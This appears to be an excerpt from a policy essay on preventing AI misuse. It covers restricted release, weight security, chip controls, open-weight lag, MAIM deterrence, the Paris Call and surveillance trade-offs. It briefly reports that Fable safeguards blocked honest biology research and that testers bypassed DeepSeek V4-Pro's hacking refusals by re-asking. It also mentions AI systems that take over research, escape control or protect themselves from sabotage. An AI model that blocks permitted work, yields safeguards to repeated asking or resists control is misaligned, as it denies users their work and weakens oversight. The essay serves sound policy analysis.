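|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of strong models | Each attacker's capability | Attackers find another model that is nearly as good |
| Protection of model weights | The number of attackers with a strong model | One thief copies the weights |
| Control of AI chips | The number of copies an attacker can run | Smuggling, or models that need fewer chips |
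| Alignment | The number of hostile AI systems | One developer gets it wrong |
| Deterrence | The number of attackers who think an attack worthwhile | Some attackers are anonymous or have nothing to lose |

Anthropic's two newest models are an example of restricted release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic introduced the first such pair in June, it released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Restricting release lowers two quantities in the formula, because attackers get less help from the model and defenders can use it to remove flaws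 before attackers find them.

The safeguards also get in the way of honest users. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected those on Fable 5 to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected more, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were passed to another model, and Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The safeguards also reduce privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* links a 30-day data retention period to a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and warns customers that safety monitoring and possible government visibility now go together.

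*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes safeguards like these in a larger plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. It calls this *nonproliferation*, after the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In this plan, safeguards serve the same purpose as DNA screening, protecting model weights is like keeping weapons designs secret, and tracking AI chips is like tracking uranium.

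A restriction on a model lasts only until somebody steals its weights, because a company can't recall a copy. If five developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing their weights, the chance that at least one loses them within three years is about 26%. Hendrycks and colleagues regard fixing known flaws in the developers' computers as the manageable part. It is harder to stop insiders from leaking the weights without making research impossible.

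Chips are easier to control because nobody can copy them over the internet. Governments can keep inventories, watch shipments, check that owners destroy obsolete chips, and require firmware that reveals a chip's location. These controls limit attackers even after they steal a model. If each copy needs eight chips, an attacker with 80 smuggled chips can run only ten copies, while one with 80,000 can run ten thousand. They do less to stop a lone attacker who needs only one copy. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best earlier models within a year.

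Alignment reduces the number of AI systems that become attackers. It also gives defenders AI they can trust, which raises their effective budget. Byrnes's pessimism about friendly AI systems is a reason to value the first effect more than the second.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting the best models does little once anyone can download one that is just as capable. The latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, counting back to when a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score on a general index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

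The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so estimates of it depend on when one measures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The delay seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the October figure doesn't mean the delay has grown again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

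An open release is also permanent. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that government directives have forced Anthropic to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models. But nobody can pull an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. An open model's safeguards can't be relied on either. When AISI tested the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the older closed model Claude Opus 4.5.

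Open-weight models are already good enough to exploit slow updates. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM 5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

People therefore disagree about whether to restrict open models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

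The United States has so far left open models alone. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly don't cover them, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its examples show what people would lose under a blanket ban. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither would help an attacker much. A rule limited to the most capable models would avoid most of that loss, although it would have to keep changing as small models improve.

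### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and small states. For the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state that gained sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first by secretly spoiling its training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its data centers. Knowing this, no state would try to build it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

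They worry most about what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. They think people who pursued this at full speed would probably lose control.

Competition could still push states to accept that risk. If two rivals each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%, and with five rivals it is 41%. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

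MAIM can fail if sabotage isn't reliable enough. Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100, the attempt costs 20, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. The state should try unless the chance of sabotage is above 80%. If the project depends on one data center, which rivals could disable 90% of the time, the threat deters the state. But if the state spreads the work over five sites and any one of them could finish it, rivals must disable all five, which they manage only 59% of the time. The attempt is then worthwhile, unless the extra sites cost too much.

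Rivals also have to notice the project in time. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a data center doing dangerous AI research looks much like one doing ordinary work, and satellites can't detect a better algorithm. Rivals who act too early may attack a harmless project, but if they wait too long, the AI may be able to protect itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states give one another some view into their data centers and say clearly in advance how they would respond to each step. That would help, but it requires much the same inspection as a treaty to halt dangerous research. They dismiss a voluntary halt partly because nobody could verify it. MAIM's advantage is that a state can act on what its spies learn without the other side's consent, but the state still has to find out what its rival is doing.

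The most serious objection is that an attack on a data center could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centers far from cities and beginning with covert measures. These steps would reduce deaths from a strike and give both sides a chance to stop. But a nuclear power might still treat the loss of its most important project as more than a limited incident.

MAIM also does nothing about terrorists, who have no large data centers to lose, so the plan also needs nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues would let most technologies that help defenders more than attackers spread freely. They would restrict those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe, including AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction. They leave open what to do about technologies that favor attackers but can do only local harm. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United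 States tried to build a shield against nuclear missiles but never made it reliable enough to replace deterrence.

### Prevention has weak links too

If a single careless developer could release a catastrophic AI system, prevention itself follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose there are k developers or states, and each independently keeps to an agreement with probability 0.99:

| Number of parties (k) | Chance that all comply |
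|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

For 100 parties to have a 95% chance of full compliance, each would have to be 99.95% reliable. Inspection can make up for much of the shortfall when parties are less reliable. If each is 99% reliable and inspectors catch 90% of violations early enough to stop them, the chance that no party gets away with a violation is about 90%.

A *chokepoint* helps by reducing the number of parties that matter. If 100 developers depend on three chip suppliers, and the suppliers refuse to serve anyone who breaks the rules, prevention depends mainly on those three. If each supplier is 99% likely to comply, the chance that all three do is about 97%. This works only while the developers have no other source of chips, and strict rules give them a reason to look for one.

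Falling costs raise k. If training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and the price drops to a tenth every two years, it will cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. Many thousands of businesses could then afford what only governments and very large companies can afford today. Open weights raise k even faster, because nobody who downloads a model has to train it. With a million downloads, someone will misuse the model at any plausible rate of good behavior, so prevention has to happen before the release.

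Countries also have a reason to free-ride, since careful countries give up speed while everyone shares the safety. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few powerful states may benefit enough from AI safety to provide it whatever others do. Such a state could set and enforce standards largely for its own benefit and still protect other countries. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that states acting alone may provoke one another into racing.

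### The Paris Call

The most recent attempt at coordination is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and the declaration was open to new endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

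The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing where appropriate. They also promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to work on sharing early warnings of serious incidents.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

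How much the absences matter depends on the promise. The benefits of sharing warnings about incidents roughly add up, so nine governments that share them are better off than nine that don't, even if the United States and China stay out. Good methods for testing models are close to best-shot, because absentees can use them too. The promise to be able to shut down a dangerous model depends more on the weakest link, because OpenAI's ability to shut down its own models wouldn't help if Google or a Chinese company lost control of one.

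Open models are another gap. The companies that make Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek are on neither list. Hugging Face, where developers share models, did sign, and it could limit their distribution to some extent. But the signatories only acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards. They didn't agree to stop hosting the modified models, which people could share elsewhere anyway.

### If anyone could destroy a city

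Nick Bostrom makes an extreme form of the argument for prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if people had been able to make them at home from ordinary materials, cities might not have survived.

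Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes fundamentally. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a weapon capable of such devastation. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis.

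If a billion people could build such a weapon and one in a million wanted to, there would be 1,000 attackers. If police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, they would have only a 0.004% chance of stopping them all. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, police could miss only about one attacker in 20,000. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger global governance and near-total surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He says a vulnerable world might need these measures, and he acknowledges that they could be abused.

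The main objection to a system able to watch everyone is that it could help a government crush all opposition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 0.1% but added a 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it.

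The system would also make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag a million innocent people while looking for those 1,000 attackers. More than 99.9% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Investigators could clear most of them, but they would have to intrude on a million people's lives to do so.

If power were concentrated, people would depend on their rulers' generosity and have no way to insist on it. This would be true even if advanced AI made society so rich that selfish rulers could cheaply give everyone a good life, as a defender of concentrated power might argue. Such a defender would also be assuming that the rulers keep control of their own AI.

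This objection is much weaker against controls on a few chokepoints. Inspecting a few dozen data centers, or checking orders for dangerous DNA, doesn't intrude on most people's lives. The conflict with liberty becomes severe when the dangerous capability is already in millions of homes. Anyone who fears mass surveillance therefore has a reason to support narrow controls early, as long as the controls have clear limits that independent courts can enforce.

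### Using the time

Prevention doesn't have to last forever to be worthwhile. Suppose a society faces a 10% risk of catastrophe each year. Imperfect restrictions could cut that to 2%, while strong defenses could cut it to 0.5% but would take five years to build. Over 50 years, its prospects are:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5% |
| Restrictions only, for all 50 years | 36% |
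| Defenses only | 47% |
| Restrictions until the defenses are ready | 72% |

Even leaky restrictions are valuable because they reduce the risk during the years before the defenses exist. Keeping them permanently without building the defenses would be a poor plan, since a 2% risk adds up over decades. These figures assume that the defenses work. If no affordable defense can reduce the risk, as Bostrom fears for some technologies, a temporary restriction only postpones the problem.

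Present delays are short compared with the work defenders have to do. If health care organizations take 491 days to install a repair, a lead of 93 days covers less than a fifth of that time, and the six or seven months that Epoch AI estimates for hacking cover less than half. A company that fixes half of its remaining weaknesses every three months would have a quarter of them left after six months, which in the formula has the same effect as quadrupling its defense budget. A hospital that takes 16 months to fix half would still have about 77% of them then.

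Speeding up the slowest defenders may therefore do more good than lengthening the delay. A government that restricts a model could also fund that work and lift the restriction once defenders are fast enough, for example when most hospitals can install an urgent patch within two weeks.
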